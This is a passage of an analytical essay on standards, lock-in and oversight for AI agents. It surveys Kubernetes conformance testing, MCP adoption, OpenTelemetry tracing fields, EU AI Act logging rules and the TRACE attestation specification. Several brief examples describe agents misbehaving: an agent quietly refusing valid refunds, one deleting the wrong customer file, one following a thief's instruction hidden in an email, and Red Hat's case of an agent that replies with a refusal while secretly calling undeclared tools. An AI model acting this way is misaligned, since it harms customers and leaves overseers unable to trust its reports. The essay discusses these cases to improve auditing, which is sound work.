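In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that economists have been too quick to treat lock-in as a failure. An early choice may last for decades without doing harm, or it may turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not. They think this is rare, because whoever knows of a better technology can profit from organising the switch to it. The technology's owner can subsidise the first users and recover the money once the network has grown.

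Sony's Betamax video format lost an early lead to a rival that buyers preferred. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. VHS outsold Betamax within months, mainly because VHS tapes ran longer.

This is a good argument against assuming that the first popular agent toolkit must win, but it applies less well to free safety software than to video recorders. Buyers could see that one machine recorded for four hours and another for two, while people choosing a toolkit can't easily see which one would stop a future fraud. The owner of a safer open-source toolkit also can't recover an early subsidy by charging for the code later, since anyone may copy it. A cloud company can recover the money through its other products, but a university group with a better tool probably can't.

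Laboratory experiments support both sides. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which people chose repeatedly between two platforms and never got stuck on the worse one in sixty runs. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) repeated the experiment with Norwegian business students in markets of four. Each market had only one platform for the first five rounds, and then students chose freely for ten rounds.

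With the original payoffs, the better platform overcame the worse one's head start and soon held more than 80% of the market. Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff on the worse platform from 13 points to 24. A player could earn it only when the group had split between the platforms, so in standard theory the change should not have affected where the group settled. But after the change, the better platform's share was below 30% in the final ten rounds of a 45-round session. Four students are a poor model of an industry, but the experiment suggests that people's ability to escape a worse platform is fragile.

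AI agents may themselves make it easier to switch away from a vendor's tool. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents can translate between data formats and write the code that connects two services, work that used to discourage companies from switching. They also cite WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, where the best score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

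Translating a company's safety rules is riskier than moving its contact list. Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents can invent a correspondence between two formats or drop an important field. If the translation dropped the retailer's $500 limit, the refund agent would keep working, and the retailer might not notice until losses appeared. Governance toolkits also attach to the agent frameworks that connect individual services, and Marro and Torr warn that lock-in could move from those services to the frameworks and models connecting them.

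### Why a vendor gives the tool away

A vendor's most obvious motive for giving away a governance tool is to sell something else. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) compares the agent platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three companies offer hosting, storage and identity services for agents and charge for them through cloud billing. Businesses that worry about what their agents might do will buy less of these services. A free toolkit that eases the worry can therefore pay for itself through cloud sales.

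Microsoft's products fit this explanation well. Microsoft sells Foundry, which now offers a managed policy engine, and an identity service for agents called Entra Agent ID. The toolkit's core packages run without Microsoft's cloud, so users don't have to buy anything. But a company that likes the free toolkit and finds it laborious to run is a natural customer for the managed version.

Influence over the design is a second motive, and people in the open-source world discuss it openly. *What Agentic AI Asks of Open Source Strategy* (Jiménez Santamaría, 2026), written for the Linux Foundation, tells companies that early participation in emerging standards "creates strategic influence". That advice is for companies adopting such software, but it applies more strongly to the company that writes the first version. Microsoft's engineers chose the trust formula and the five checkpoints in its control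 specification, and later contributors have to argue for changes to a working design. Microsoft's wish for an "open industry specification" fits this motive, as does its plan to hand the toolkit to a foundation, since rivals are more likely to adopt a design that Microsoft no longer owns. The plan would be weaker evidence of a desire for control if Microsoft's staff also gave up control over which changes the project accepts.

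Microsoft also stands to improve its reputation. It advertised its toolkit as the first to address all ten of OWASP's risks, and a company that sells agents to banks and hospitals benefits from looking careful. Yet it published a long page of the toolkit's limitations, which would be surprising if the toolkit were only for publicity. Engineers would have found many of those gaps anyway, so disclosing them may help Microsoft's reputation among the people who choose the software.

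Microsoft probably also wants fewer incidents, because a widely reported disaster with one company's agent could put other customers off. The toolkit is mixed evidence of this. Its engineers built real controls but let it allow everything when no rules are loaded, and Microsoft has not published a comparison of incidents with and without it. Microsoft has the most commercial reason to prevent failures that would frighten its customers. It has less to lose from a retailer's agent that quietly refuses valid refunds, because the retailer may not mind and the shoppers don't buy from Microsoft.

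### Working code against a committee

People who prefer working software to standards committees like to cite the victory of TCP/IP over the formally backed OSI standards. ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, began operating in 1969. An informal group of graduate students designed the first protocol for communication between its computers. That protocol could not handle the radio and satellite networks that the department's research agency, DARPA, was building in the 1970s, so researchers developed TCP/IP to connect different kinds of networks.

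Bucknall and colleagues attribute much of OSI's failure to the way its committees worked. National delegations negotiated complete specifications before anyone had built the software. They had to reconcile many competing interests, and the resulting standards were so complex that engineers struggled to make different versions work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which took over the internet's protocols in 1986, required each proposal to come with a working implementation. David Clark, one of its leaders, described this approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". The growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to replace.

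But TCP/IP was hardly a product of the free market. The Defense Department, through DARPA, paid for most of the internet's early development. In the model's terms, public money supported the network while it was still too small to attract many users on its own. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET permanently shut off its old protocol, which forced everyone on the network to use TCP/IP. Governments in the United States and Europe also backed the losing standard, OSI, with mandates that later faded. This history shows that working code can beat a committee with official support, but it doesn't show that private companies set better standards than governments, because a government paid for the working code.

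The early internet researchers trusted one another and gave security a low priority. TCP/IP had no way to verify the stated source of a message, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected.

Repairs to the internet's protocols have been slow. DNSSEC, which lets computers verify entries in the internet's address directory, came out in 2005, but its adoption is still below 10%. IPv6, the successor to the internet's addressing system, dates from 1998 and reaches about half of users. It is not backwards compatible with the old system, so early adopters took on a large burden to join a small network. Encryption of ordinary web traffic also took about two decades to become standard.

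### How widely people use MCP

MCP took the same route of releasing working software first, but it moved much faster and with almost entirely corporate money. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, a direct competitor, began supporting it across its products in March 2025. OpenAI's decision may be the strongest evidence of MCP's success, because a company doesn't usually adopt a rival's specification unless it thinks customers will want it or a separate standard would fail.

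Bucknall and colleagues cite a count by Stein of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch. A server is a small program that makes tools available to agents, and MCP now supports more than 170,000 tools. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. This comparison overstates MCP's growth, because one developer can write a server in a short time, whereas an early internet host was a whole computer.

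The count is also of potential servers, and a developer can publish a server that no agent ever calls. It therefore can't establish Bucknall and colleagues' claim elsewhere that tens of thousands of servers are "already in use". A better measure would be the number of servers that receive regular tool calls from agents outside the developer's own company.

Downloads come closer to measuring use. Dey and Viradecha report more than 110 million a month in 2026, citing MCP's own maintainers. Automated systems may download the same package every time they rebuild an application, so the number of companies or agents behind that total could be far smaller. Even so, curiosity alone probably doesn't explain so many downloads. Together with OpenAI's support, they suggest that MCP is already a de facto standard for connecting agents to tools.

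MCP has also started to show how hard it is to change a popular standard. In March 2025 its designers added an optional way for client programs to register with a server, and Zhou and colleagues later found widespread flaws in this mechanism. The November 2025 version of the specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

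## Kubernetes and the limits of a conformance test

Microsoft hopes its toolkit will follow the same course as Kubernetes. Google released Kubernetes for free and gave it to a foundation, and Google's competitors then built products on it. A certification programme has backed the Kubernetes name since 2017, which is long enough to judge how much such a programme does for safety.

Companies commonly package a program and the files it needs in a container that runs on almost any server. A large retailer may have thousands of containers spread over hundreds of servers. Kubernetes chooses a server for each container, restarts those that crash and adds copies when traffic rises. The servers it manages are called a cluster. The smallest unit it starts is a pod, which holds one or more containers.

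In June 2014 Google announced Kubernetes, which drew on its experience with Borg, the system that ran its own data centres. Version 1.0 came out on 10 July 2015, according to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), the project's history of one of its security features. That month the Linux Foundation announced the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), whose highest-paying members get seats on its board, and Kubernetes became its first project. Google was far behind Amazon in cloud computing, so it clearly stood to gain from software that let customers move between clouds. In late 2017 Microsoft and Amazon announced services that run Kubernetes for their customers.

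### What the test covers

If each cloud company had altered Kubernetes to suit itself, customers would have lost the ability to move between providers. CNCF therefore opened a conformance programme on 13 November 2017 (Linux Foundation, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program with 32 Conformant Distributions*, 2017). By late 2025 the programme had certified more than 100 products, according to *AI Conformant Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters* (Sabbour and Zhang, 2025).

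The tests check that Kubernetes does what other software expects of it. One test starts a pod that prints some text, then looks for that text in the pod's log. In Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2023), Riaan Kleinhans, who led the conformance work, recalls that in 2018 the tests reached only about 11% of endpoints, the operations that other software can request. CNCF's governing board funded more tests on the condition that the project accept no new feature unless its stable operations came with conformance tests. The project reported full coverage in version 1.27, but counted only the endpoints it considers eligible.

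CNCF has vendors test their own products. A vendor runs a free test program on its cluster and posts the logs in a public repository. The run can take an hour or more. Automated checks look for missing or failed tests before a reviewer accepts the result. SIG Architecture, the group of contributors responsible for the overall design of Kubernetes, defines conformance.

Anyone may copy and sell the code, but a vendor needs passing results to call its product "XYZ Kubernetes" or to display the Certified Kubernetes logo. The permission expires unless the vendor keeps passing with newer versions. CNCF's terms also forbid vendors from stopping customers from running the same tests, which is a good safeguard against cheating. If a customer's run fails, the Linux Foundation can give the vendor 30 days to fix the product and pass again.

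Under the same terms, a vendor whose product passes may not advertise it as "certified by CNCF". The Linux Foundation offers the programme "with all faults". The foundation limits its liability to the fees a vendor has paid to take part, which are zero for CNCF members.

### How a certified cluster can be unsafe

Sable (2021) points out in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* that a pod can be a simple web server or a command prompt with full control of the underlying server and all its data. The usual access rules in Kubernetes determine who may create a pod but don't check its settings. To block dangerous pods, a cluster needs an admission controller, which inspects each request before Kubernetes acts on it. The controller does much the same job as the policy engine in an agent toolkit.

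The Kubernetes conformance test does not cover policy enforcement. The project's rules limit the test to stable features that every cluster must have, and they give "policy enforcement" as an example of an optional feature. They also exclude anything that needs an admission controller beyond the default ones. In 2023 even the access rules counted as optional, and contributors were still discussing whether to test them under a separate profile.

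A retailer could therefore buy a certified product, keep its default settings and let a junior engineer create pods. If the engineer starts a pod with full control of its server, the pod can read the data of every other program on that server, and the cluster would still pass every conformance test. A very strict cluster might have more trouble passing, since the project acknowledges that some of the tests require privileged access.

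Two measurements indicate roughly how common unsafe settings are. In May 2022 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, searched the entire older internet address space (IPv4) for Kubernetes control interfaces. It found 454,729, of which 381,645 (84%) answered its request. Shadowserver cautioned that an answer did not mean a cluster was open to attack, but it thought most owners had probably not intended to expose so much.

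The other study, *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests* (2023) by Akond Rahman and colleagues, used an automated checker to search 2,039 configuration files from 92 open-source projects. It found 1,051 security misconfigurations, about one for every two files, although a single file can contain several. The total mixes serious and minor faults, because it includes missing limits on memory and processing power as well as settings that weaken a pod's isolation. Neither study compared certified products with others, so they can't show whether certification helps, only that unsafe configuration remained common years after the programme began.

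### From no control to an unrestricted default

Kubernetes 1.0 had little to stop a dangerous pod beyond one experimental plugin. OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, already had a control for this, and contributors spent nine months adapting it. The project accepted the result, PodSecurityPolicy, in February 2016, and the software that enforced it followed in May.

With PodSecurityPolicy switched on and no policy written, Kubernetes refused every pod, the opposite of the default in Microsoft's agent toolkit. Because of this, the project could never switch the feature on for everyone. Administrators also had no trial mode to see what a policy would block before enforcing it. Because only some users turned the feature on, it got too little testing and often broke when other features changed. Sable adds that almost everyone found it confusing and that administrators could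 easily grant wider permissions than they intended.

SIG Auth, the Kubernetes contributors responsible for authentication and access, decided to abandon Pod Security Policy. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Manage Kubernetes Pod Security Policy Deprecation* (2021) dates their announcement to December 2020. Kubernetes formally deprecated the feature in version 1.21 in April 2021 and removed it in version 1.25 in August 2022.

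Users had to make the move themselves. *Kubernetes Deprecations and Removals v1.20/21/22* (2021), from the European physics laboratory CERN, told the laboratory's users to review their deployments. Companies with a few simple policies could switch to the built-in replacement, but Sable expected those with elaborate policies to find it too limited and need a separate product. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a substitute, warned that the removal could leave many users exposed. It had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but a company that upgraded without any replacement would have lost its protection.

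The contributors had learned that most users wanted only two or three policies, so they wrote three and called them the Pod Security Standards. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" blocks the best-known ways for a pod to gain extra privileges but allows pods with ordinary settings, and "restricted" follows security best practice. An administrator can apply a policy to one part of a cluster at a time and turn on warnings before enforcing it.

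Sable hoped that the replacement could "eventually be active by default". The controller is now built in, but the documentation for Kubernetes 1.34, released in August 2025, still gives "privileged" as the level that applies when nobody has chosen one. Ten years after version 1.0, the default would accept the pod with full control of its server. Vendors can set a stricter default, as Sidero Labs does in Talos, its version of Kubernetes, which applies "baseline" to everything except the system's own components. The conformance test does not require other vendors to do the same.

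### Advice from governments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published its *Application Container Security Guide* in September 2017. The guide describes risks in containers and in the systems that manage them, and recommends ways to reduce those risks. In August 2021, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to securing Kubernetes itself. They advised administrators to run pods with as few privileges as possible, separate networks, require strong authentication and keep audit logs.

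Private companies did not have to follow any of these documents unless a customer wrote them into a contract. The Defense Department imposes a Kubernetes security checklist, but only on its own systems. A retailer could ignore all of the documents without breaking any rule and still buy certified Kubernetes.

The NSA and CISA also had to keep up with decisions made by the Kubernetes project. The first edition of their guide included a sample PodSecurityPolicy, although the project had deprecated the feature four months earlier. The agencies revised the guide in March 2022 to cover the replacement. Government guidance on a privately run project can add advice that the project's own tests omit, but agencies have to keep revising it as the software changes.

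### A dispute over Istio's name

Google handled Istio differently. Istio manages and encrypts traffic between programs, often on Kubernetes. Google launched it with IBM and Lyft in 2017, and in July 2020 transferred the Istio trademark to the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation Google had set up to hold the trademarks of open-source projects. IBM objected publicly, saying the partners had agreed at the start that Istio would go to CNCF once it was mature.

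The transfer didn't change the code or its licence, and IBM could keep using the software. But IBM had put years of engineering into a product whose name it might later need permission to use. The project applied to join CNCF in April 2022 and was accepted that September. CNCF expects its projects to transfer their trademarks to the Linux Foundation, so joining removed the main cause of the dispute.

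Istio's history suggests that companies using Microsoft's agent toolkit should find out, before they invest much in it, whether its name would go to a foundation along with the code. The organisation that controls the name can also decide whether there is a conformance test.

### What AI conformance adds

In November 2025, CNCF launched a second programme for clusters that run AI. *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (CNCF, 2025) lists the programme's aims as interoperability, reliability and less fragmentation. A product must pass the ordinary Kubernetes tests before it can apply.

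The original list of requirements mostly concerns expensive hardware. Platforms must let users request particular kinds of processor, add servers when work is waiting, and report how busy each processor is. The one requirement that Sabbour and Zhang, who work on Microsoft's Kubernetes service, list under security is that programs sharing a cluster must not gain unauthorised access to one another's AI processors. This protects customers from each other but does not govern what an AI system does with the processor it is allowed to use.

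CNCF (2026) reported in March that certified platforms had increased from 18 to 31 and that the programme now covered agents. It promised agents "a safe space" to work in, with no chance of escaping their limits. But the three new technical benchmarks it named were about fast networking between pods, routing requests to models, and splitting a model's work between machines.

Other documents from the programme suggest that the agent requirements were still to come. In *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, the programme's introduction for vendors, CNCF includes agents in the scope but asks volunteers to help identify the requirements for them. *Advancing Kubernetes AI Conformance*, a conference presentation by Kuo, Tang and Fahlandt, lists "agents?" on the roadmap for version 1.37.

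A demonstration by the software company SUSE shows how little a conformance test needs to examine AI behaviour. For SUSE's *CNCF AI Conformance*, engineers checked the requirement on splitting a model's work by using a simulator in place of a real model. The simulator replied to a greeting with a line from *Hamlet*. SUSE rightly counted this as a success, because the requirement concerns how a request travels through the cluster, not whether the answer makes sense.

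The AI programme also began by requiring weaker evidence than the older one. Vendors fill in a checklist and link to public documents that support their answers, and CNCF reviews the submission. In *[Announcement] Transitioning WG AI Conformance to a SIG Arch Subproject* (Kuo, 2026), Janet Kuo of Google, one of the programme's leaders, made automated testing its main goal for 2026.

The working group's founders deliberately kept its scope narrow. In a mailing-list discussion, *Whats the point of having a WG if we don't state what its goals are?* (2025), one participant listed testing, ethics and governance as parts of AI conformance. Laura Santamaria replied with the group's charter, which limits the work to the capabilities, interfaces and configurations that a cluster must offer. That limit is reasonable for engineers who know clusters well, but it means that an "AI conformance" badge does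 not show whether the AI is safe, and buyers may not realise this.

The Kubernetes project does have a tool for containing agents, called Agent Sandbox, which Kubernetes (2026) described in March 2026. It gives each agent its own isolated environment, and administrators install it separately. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* contains stricter rules, which require an extra layer of isolation between the agent and the server and keep the agent off the server's own network. The project calls these rules "Secure by Default", yet publishes them as an example for administrators to apply themselves.

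Kubernetes' newer Workload Conformance Working Group may come closer to testing what applications do. *Announcing the Workload Conformance Working Group* (2026) explains that existing programmes test the cluster but not the applications running on it. The group is writing a standard for how applications behave while they run. However, the problem the announcement describes is that operators have to check each application by hand before maintenance or an upgrade. An agent could behave correctly during an upgrade and still pay refunds to thieves.

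### What carries over to agent tools

A foundation could use a trademark in the same way to hold makers of agent toolkits to common behaviour, and its test could cover safety. The test might require a toolkit to block every action when no rules are loaded, or to record each tool call it refuses. Kubernetes left policy enforcement out of its test because its contributors had made that feature optional, not because nobody could test it. CNCF's board has shown that a funder can get a project to write tests it would otherwise have put off.

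PodSecurityPolicy is also encouraging because Kubernetes removed this flawed control about sixteen months after deprecating it, whereas repairs to the internet's protocols have taken decades. Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to such repairs into practical ones, such as keeping older systems working, and economic ones, where a company gains little by changing until others change too. A company could replace PodSecurityPolicy in its own clusters without waiting for anyone else, so the obstacles it faced were mostly practical. Replacing an agent toolkit would be similar as long as the company's agents deal mainly with its own systems. MCP is harder to repair because the agent and the tool often belong to different organisations, and a stricter rule on one side can break the connection.

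An equivalent of the Pod Security Standards would be difficult to write for AI agents. A pod's dangerous settings fit on a fairly short list, and software can check them before the pod starts. No such list can identify a bad refund, because the same tool call can pay an honest customer or a thief. A conformance test could establish that a toolkit enforces the retailer's $500 limit, but not that $500 is a sensible limit or that the customer's television is broken.

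Kubernetes also accepts a test into its suite only after the test has run for at least two weeks with consistent results. A rule that compares an amount with $500 would easily meet that requirement. A language model used to judge whether a refund seems reasonable might not, because its answers can vary. A foundation that copied the requirement could certify the simplest controls and leave untested the ones companies rely on for their hardest cases.

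## OpenTelemetry and the contents of an agent's record

A conformance test examines software before anything has gone wrong, so an investigator looking into an incident depends on telemetry, the records that software produces about its own activity as it runs. OpenTelemetry, which CNCF hosts alongside Kubernetes, is a widely used open format for these records. Its contributors are now deciding which facts about an agent's actions get a standard field.

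### Traces, spans and attributes

When a customer writes to the retailer's agent, the agent's framework calls a language model, the model requests a tool, and the tool queries a database. A trace records that whole chain as a set of spans, one for each step. Every span has a name, a start time, an end time and an identifier. A span also includes the identifier of its trace and usually that of its parent, the step that started it. An engineer can therefore put the steps back in order even if they ran on different machines.

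Attributes add details to a span as name-value pairs. The span for a database query, for instance, might have an attribute for the database it used. If one program labels this "db" and another "database_name", a search for either label will miss some of the records. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which list agreed names and define what each should contain.

### How rival vendors came to share a format

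Google engineers described traces and spans in a 2010 paper on Dapper, the company's internal tracing system. Other companies built similar systems, each with its own way of collecting data, so customers who wanted to change vendors had to rewrite monitoring code throughout their software. OpenTracing, which joined CNCF in 2016, gave developers a common set of functions that worked with any supporting vendor's product. Google released a rival project, OpenCensus, in January 2018. It included working collection software and handled measurements such as response times as well as traces.

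While there were two projects, anyone writing a database library had to support both or leave out some users. The projects' leaders agreed in 2019 to merge them as OpenTelemetry, and later retired both original projects.

Monitoring vendors had good commercial reasons to support OpenTelemetry. Each was paying engineers to write collection code for every major programming language and framework, and customers probably seldom chose a product because of that code. With a common format, vendors could share this work and compete on storage, search and alerts. Smaller vendors also gained a chance to win customers who had been tied to larger ones, which fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with small networks favour compatibility. Larger vendors had more to lose. Datadog, for example, accepts OpenTelemetry data but still offers its own collection software.

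Vendors of AI monitoring now give similar reasons. Arize, which added support for the AI conventions in August 2026, argues that shared names make traces portable between services. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, expects shared names to reduce translation work. Both companies benefit from agreement on names, whether or not the resulting record contains what an investigator would need.

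### What the agent conventions contain

The AI conventions cover calling a model, searching documents, creating and running an agent, and calling tools. Each attribute has a requirement level. Software must always record required attributes, and must record conditionally required ones when a stated condition holds, such as the value being available. It should record recommended attributes by default, and opt-in attributes only if the user switches them on.

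OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation's name for every tool call, plus the type of error if the call fails. It recommends recording the tool's name, type and description, and an identifier for the call. The arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool, are opt-in.

A separate page, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers the agent. It conditionally requires the agent's identifier, name and version, and an identifier for the conversation. The chat history and the system instructions (the developer's standing orders to the model) are opt-in, so by default the record contains neither the prompts nor the contents of tool calls.

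The AI-specific attributes all have the status "Development", so contributors may still rename or remove them. TrueFoundry reported in August 2026 that this status had not changed. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that, among recent versions, 1.37 replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 required a tool-call span's title to include the tool's name.

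To avoid breaking customers' dashboards, the project advises products built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their existing output unless the user chooses the new one. Two products can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but store the same model provider's name under different labels. An auditor who knows only the current label would miss the older product's records.

### Who approves the fields

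Anyone can propose a change to OpenTelemetry on GitHub. The project has an elected governance committee and a technical committee, both project-wide, and specialists review changes in their own areas. In May 2026 the project gave the AI conventions their own repository, which had 123 open issues later that month. The repository has a code-owners file, which is the usual way on GitHub to assign reviewers to each part of a project. Such files list accounts or teams, so finding out how many reviewers share an employer requires looking up each one.

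Splunk, a monitoring vendor, and Microsoft have long been among the largest contributors to OpenTelemetry as a whole. *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, published by Traceloop, another monitoring vendor, says that Traceloop leads the working group for the AI conventions. Leading the group doesn't necessarily mean controlling its approvals, and rival vendors can object. But most of the people with a commercial reason to attend probably sell monitoring or run large systems. A consumer group or a labour inspectorate could also propose a field if it had an engineer to spare to argue for it over several months.

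TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the conventions are written for developers. A developer can use the agent's name and version to identify which build failed. An auditor would also want to know who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether it stayed within them, but the conventions do not cover this.

### One deleted file

Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the wrong customer file. The span for that tool call might contain the following.

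| Field | Value | When the software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and span identifiers | 7c1e… and 04ba… | Always |
| Start and end | 14 October 2026, 09:42:07.113 to 09:42:07.391 | Always |
| Operation | execute_tool | Always |
| Tool name | delete_customer_file | By default |
| Tool description | Permanently deletes a customer's file | By default, if available |
| Call identifier | call_81c | By default, if available |
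| Error type | None | Only if the call fails |
| Arguments | Customer 48213 | Only if switched on |
| Result | One file deleted | Only if switched on |

With the default settings, the last two rows would be missing. The investigator would learn that the agent had deleted a customer's file, but not which customer's. The database's own log might identify the customer, provided the retailer keeps one and its timestamps line up with those in the agent's record.

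The parent span would add the agent's name and version, and the conversation's identifier, if the application supplies them. An investigator could use the two spans to answer some questions.

| Question | Default record | With contents switched on |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A deletion tool ran without a reported error | Also which file it deleted |
| When? | Yes, to the millisecond | Yes |
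| Which agent did it? | Usually | Usually |
| Under whose authority? | No | Only if the messages mention it |
| With what instructions? | No | Yes |
| Why? | No | In part |
| Who received a warning? | No | Only if the warning was part of the conversation |

The agent's name does not identify the manager who let the agent delete files, or show whether that permission covered this customer. The retailer could add its own attributes for the manager and the permission, but an outside auditor's software would not recognise them.

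It is harder still to determine why the agent acted. It may have misread a customer's request to leave a mailing list as a request to delete everything, followed an instruction that a thief hid in an email, or followed the retailer's own instruction to remove duplicate files. The default record would look the same in each case. The chat history would help to distinguish them, although a model's written explanation of its action may not match what caused it.

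But even a sparse trace can reveal actions that the conversation doesn't show. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes an agent that replies to an unsuitable request with "I can only help with weather-related queries". The reply looks like a proper refusal, but the trace shows that the agent first used tools it had never declared. Red Hat's test gives an agent a trust score of zero for a single violation of this kind, whereas Microsoft's toolkit deducts 17.5 points out of 1,000 for breaking a rule.

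A trace can correct the conversation only if the software created a span. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording code by hand for tool calls that automatic collection misses, so any call they overlook may leave no span. Khare, writing about a recording tool called AgentTrace, describes the same problem with other methods, such as an MCP proxy, which records only the requests that pass through it.

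### What a fuller record costs

Switching on the opt-in fields would add the missing content to the record, along with any addresses, card numbers and medical details that customers type into support chats. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any software that captured prompts to let users turn the capture off. The reasons given included privacy and the size of the data.

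If the customer had a legal right to have the data in the deleted file erased, a full record of the conversation might preserve much of what the retailer was supposed to delete. Far more employees may also have access to the monitoring system than to the customer database, and the monitoring system may belong to another company.

An agent's record can get large because the model usually receives the whole conversation again with each call. In a conversation with 20 model calls that each add 2 kilobytes of text, the text totals 40 kilobytes, but recording the full input of every call takes 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 kilobytes. At 100,000 such conversations a day, that is 42 gigabytes. OpenTelemetry's contributors had tried recording each message as a separate event, but according to Greptime, long conversations then produced a huge number of events that were painful to search.

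Companies with heavy traffic often save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Sampling works well for finding slow web pages, which will appear in the sample sooner or later, but badly for catching rare and serious events. A retailer that keeps one trace in ten at random has a 90% chance of losing the one that shows the deletion.

A better compromise would be to handle tool calls according to the damage they can do. The retailer could keep every trace that includes a deletion or a payment, record the customer's number, and store the messages in a separate database that few people can open. It could keep only a sample of the other traces. OpenTelemetry's format allows all of this, but someone at the retailer has to decide that deletions matter and configure the software to treat them that way.

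### The logging duties in EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association, these logs should help identify new risks or substantial changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor its operation.

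The Act specifies the contents of the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each session started and ended, which reference database the system used, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for other high-risk systems, including agents that screen job applicants.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. OpenTelemetry has no retention period because it is a format, and storage is up to the user. It also has no standard field for whom the deployer informed, so the deployer would have to record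 that in another file.

These duties normally don't cover the refund agent. They would apply if a hiring agent had deleted an applicant's file, but the default OpenTelemetry record would only partly meet them. It would help show which version of the agent was running and when. Without the arguments or the messages, the employer could hardly tell whether the agent had rejected someone by mistake.

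Two draft standards would make the duties more precise. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical groundwork, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Neither was final in June 2026.

*prEN 18229-1*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability as a test of the whole log. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough of the system's operation to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. OpenTelemetry's version field helps with checking the version, but checking the purpose usually requires the contents of the conversation, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default.

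The European draft is also stricter about how long logs must be kept. If a possible harm is irreversible, they must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so if a manager should have approved a deletion and nobody asked, the missing approval is an event. A span normally records a step that ran, so a missing step is not recorded unless a developer writes code to look for it.

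Under the international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, companies choose which events to log according to risk and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is in use, and that logging can slow the system down. A log entry can include a time, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data itself. VDE's summary also lists error details, including whether the system notified users and escalated the problem. These details would partly show who received a warning, although a deletion that works as programmed might not count as an error.

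A company could use OpenTelemetry and the drafts together. The drafts explain how to decide what to record without imposing a fixed format, and OpenTelemetry provides names for much of what the company chooses to record. A company that installs OpenTelemetry and keeps the defaults has skipped deciding what to record.

### TRACE and evidence from hardware

A detailed log is of little use if its owner has altered it. After an embarrassing deletion, an employee of the retailer could edit the record, or write a stricter policy and claim it had been in force all along. OPAQUE, a security company, created a specification called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) to make such deception detectable.

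Imran Siddique, who created Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, is now OPAQUE's chief platform officer. CC Summit (2026) lists Siddique as launching TRACE at its June conference. In August, Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the TRACE specification to the foundation, and credited AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, with helping to develop it. TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and does not list it among the founding collaborators.

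The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as the host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements. Siddique's stated aim is that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". Whether TRACE achieves this will depend partly on who runs the technical work.

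TRACE relies on processors that can run a program in encrypted memory, which even the machine's operator cannot read. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character. The processor signs the hash with a key rooted in the chip. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the expected one, an outsider can tell that the approved program was running on genuine hardware. Engineers call this attestation.

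TRACE combines the result with other facts about the agent in one signed record. The sample in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes a payments agent running on an AMD processor. It names the model, classifies the data as confidential, gives a hash of the policy, and notes that the software was enforcing it. For tool calls, the sample contains only a hash of the transcript and the number of calls, which is three. A public register that allows new entries but no changes to old ones makes it hard to replace the record later.

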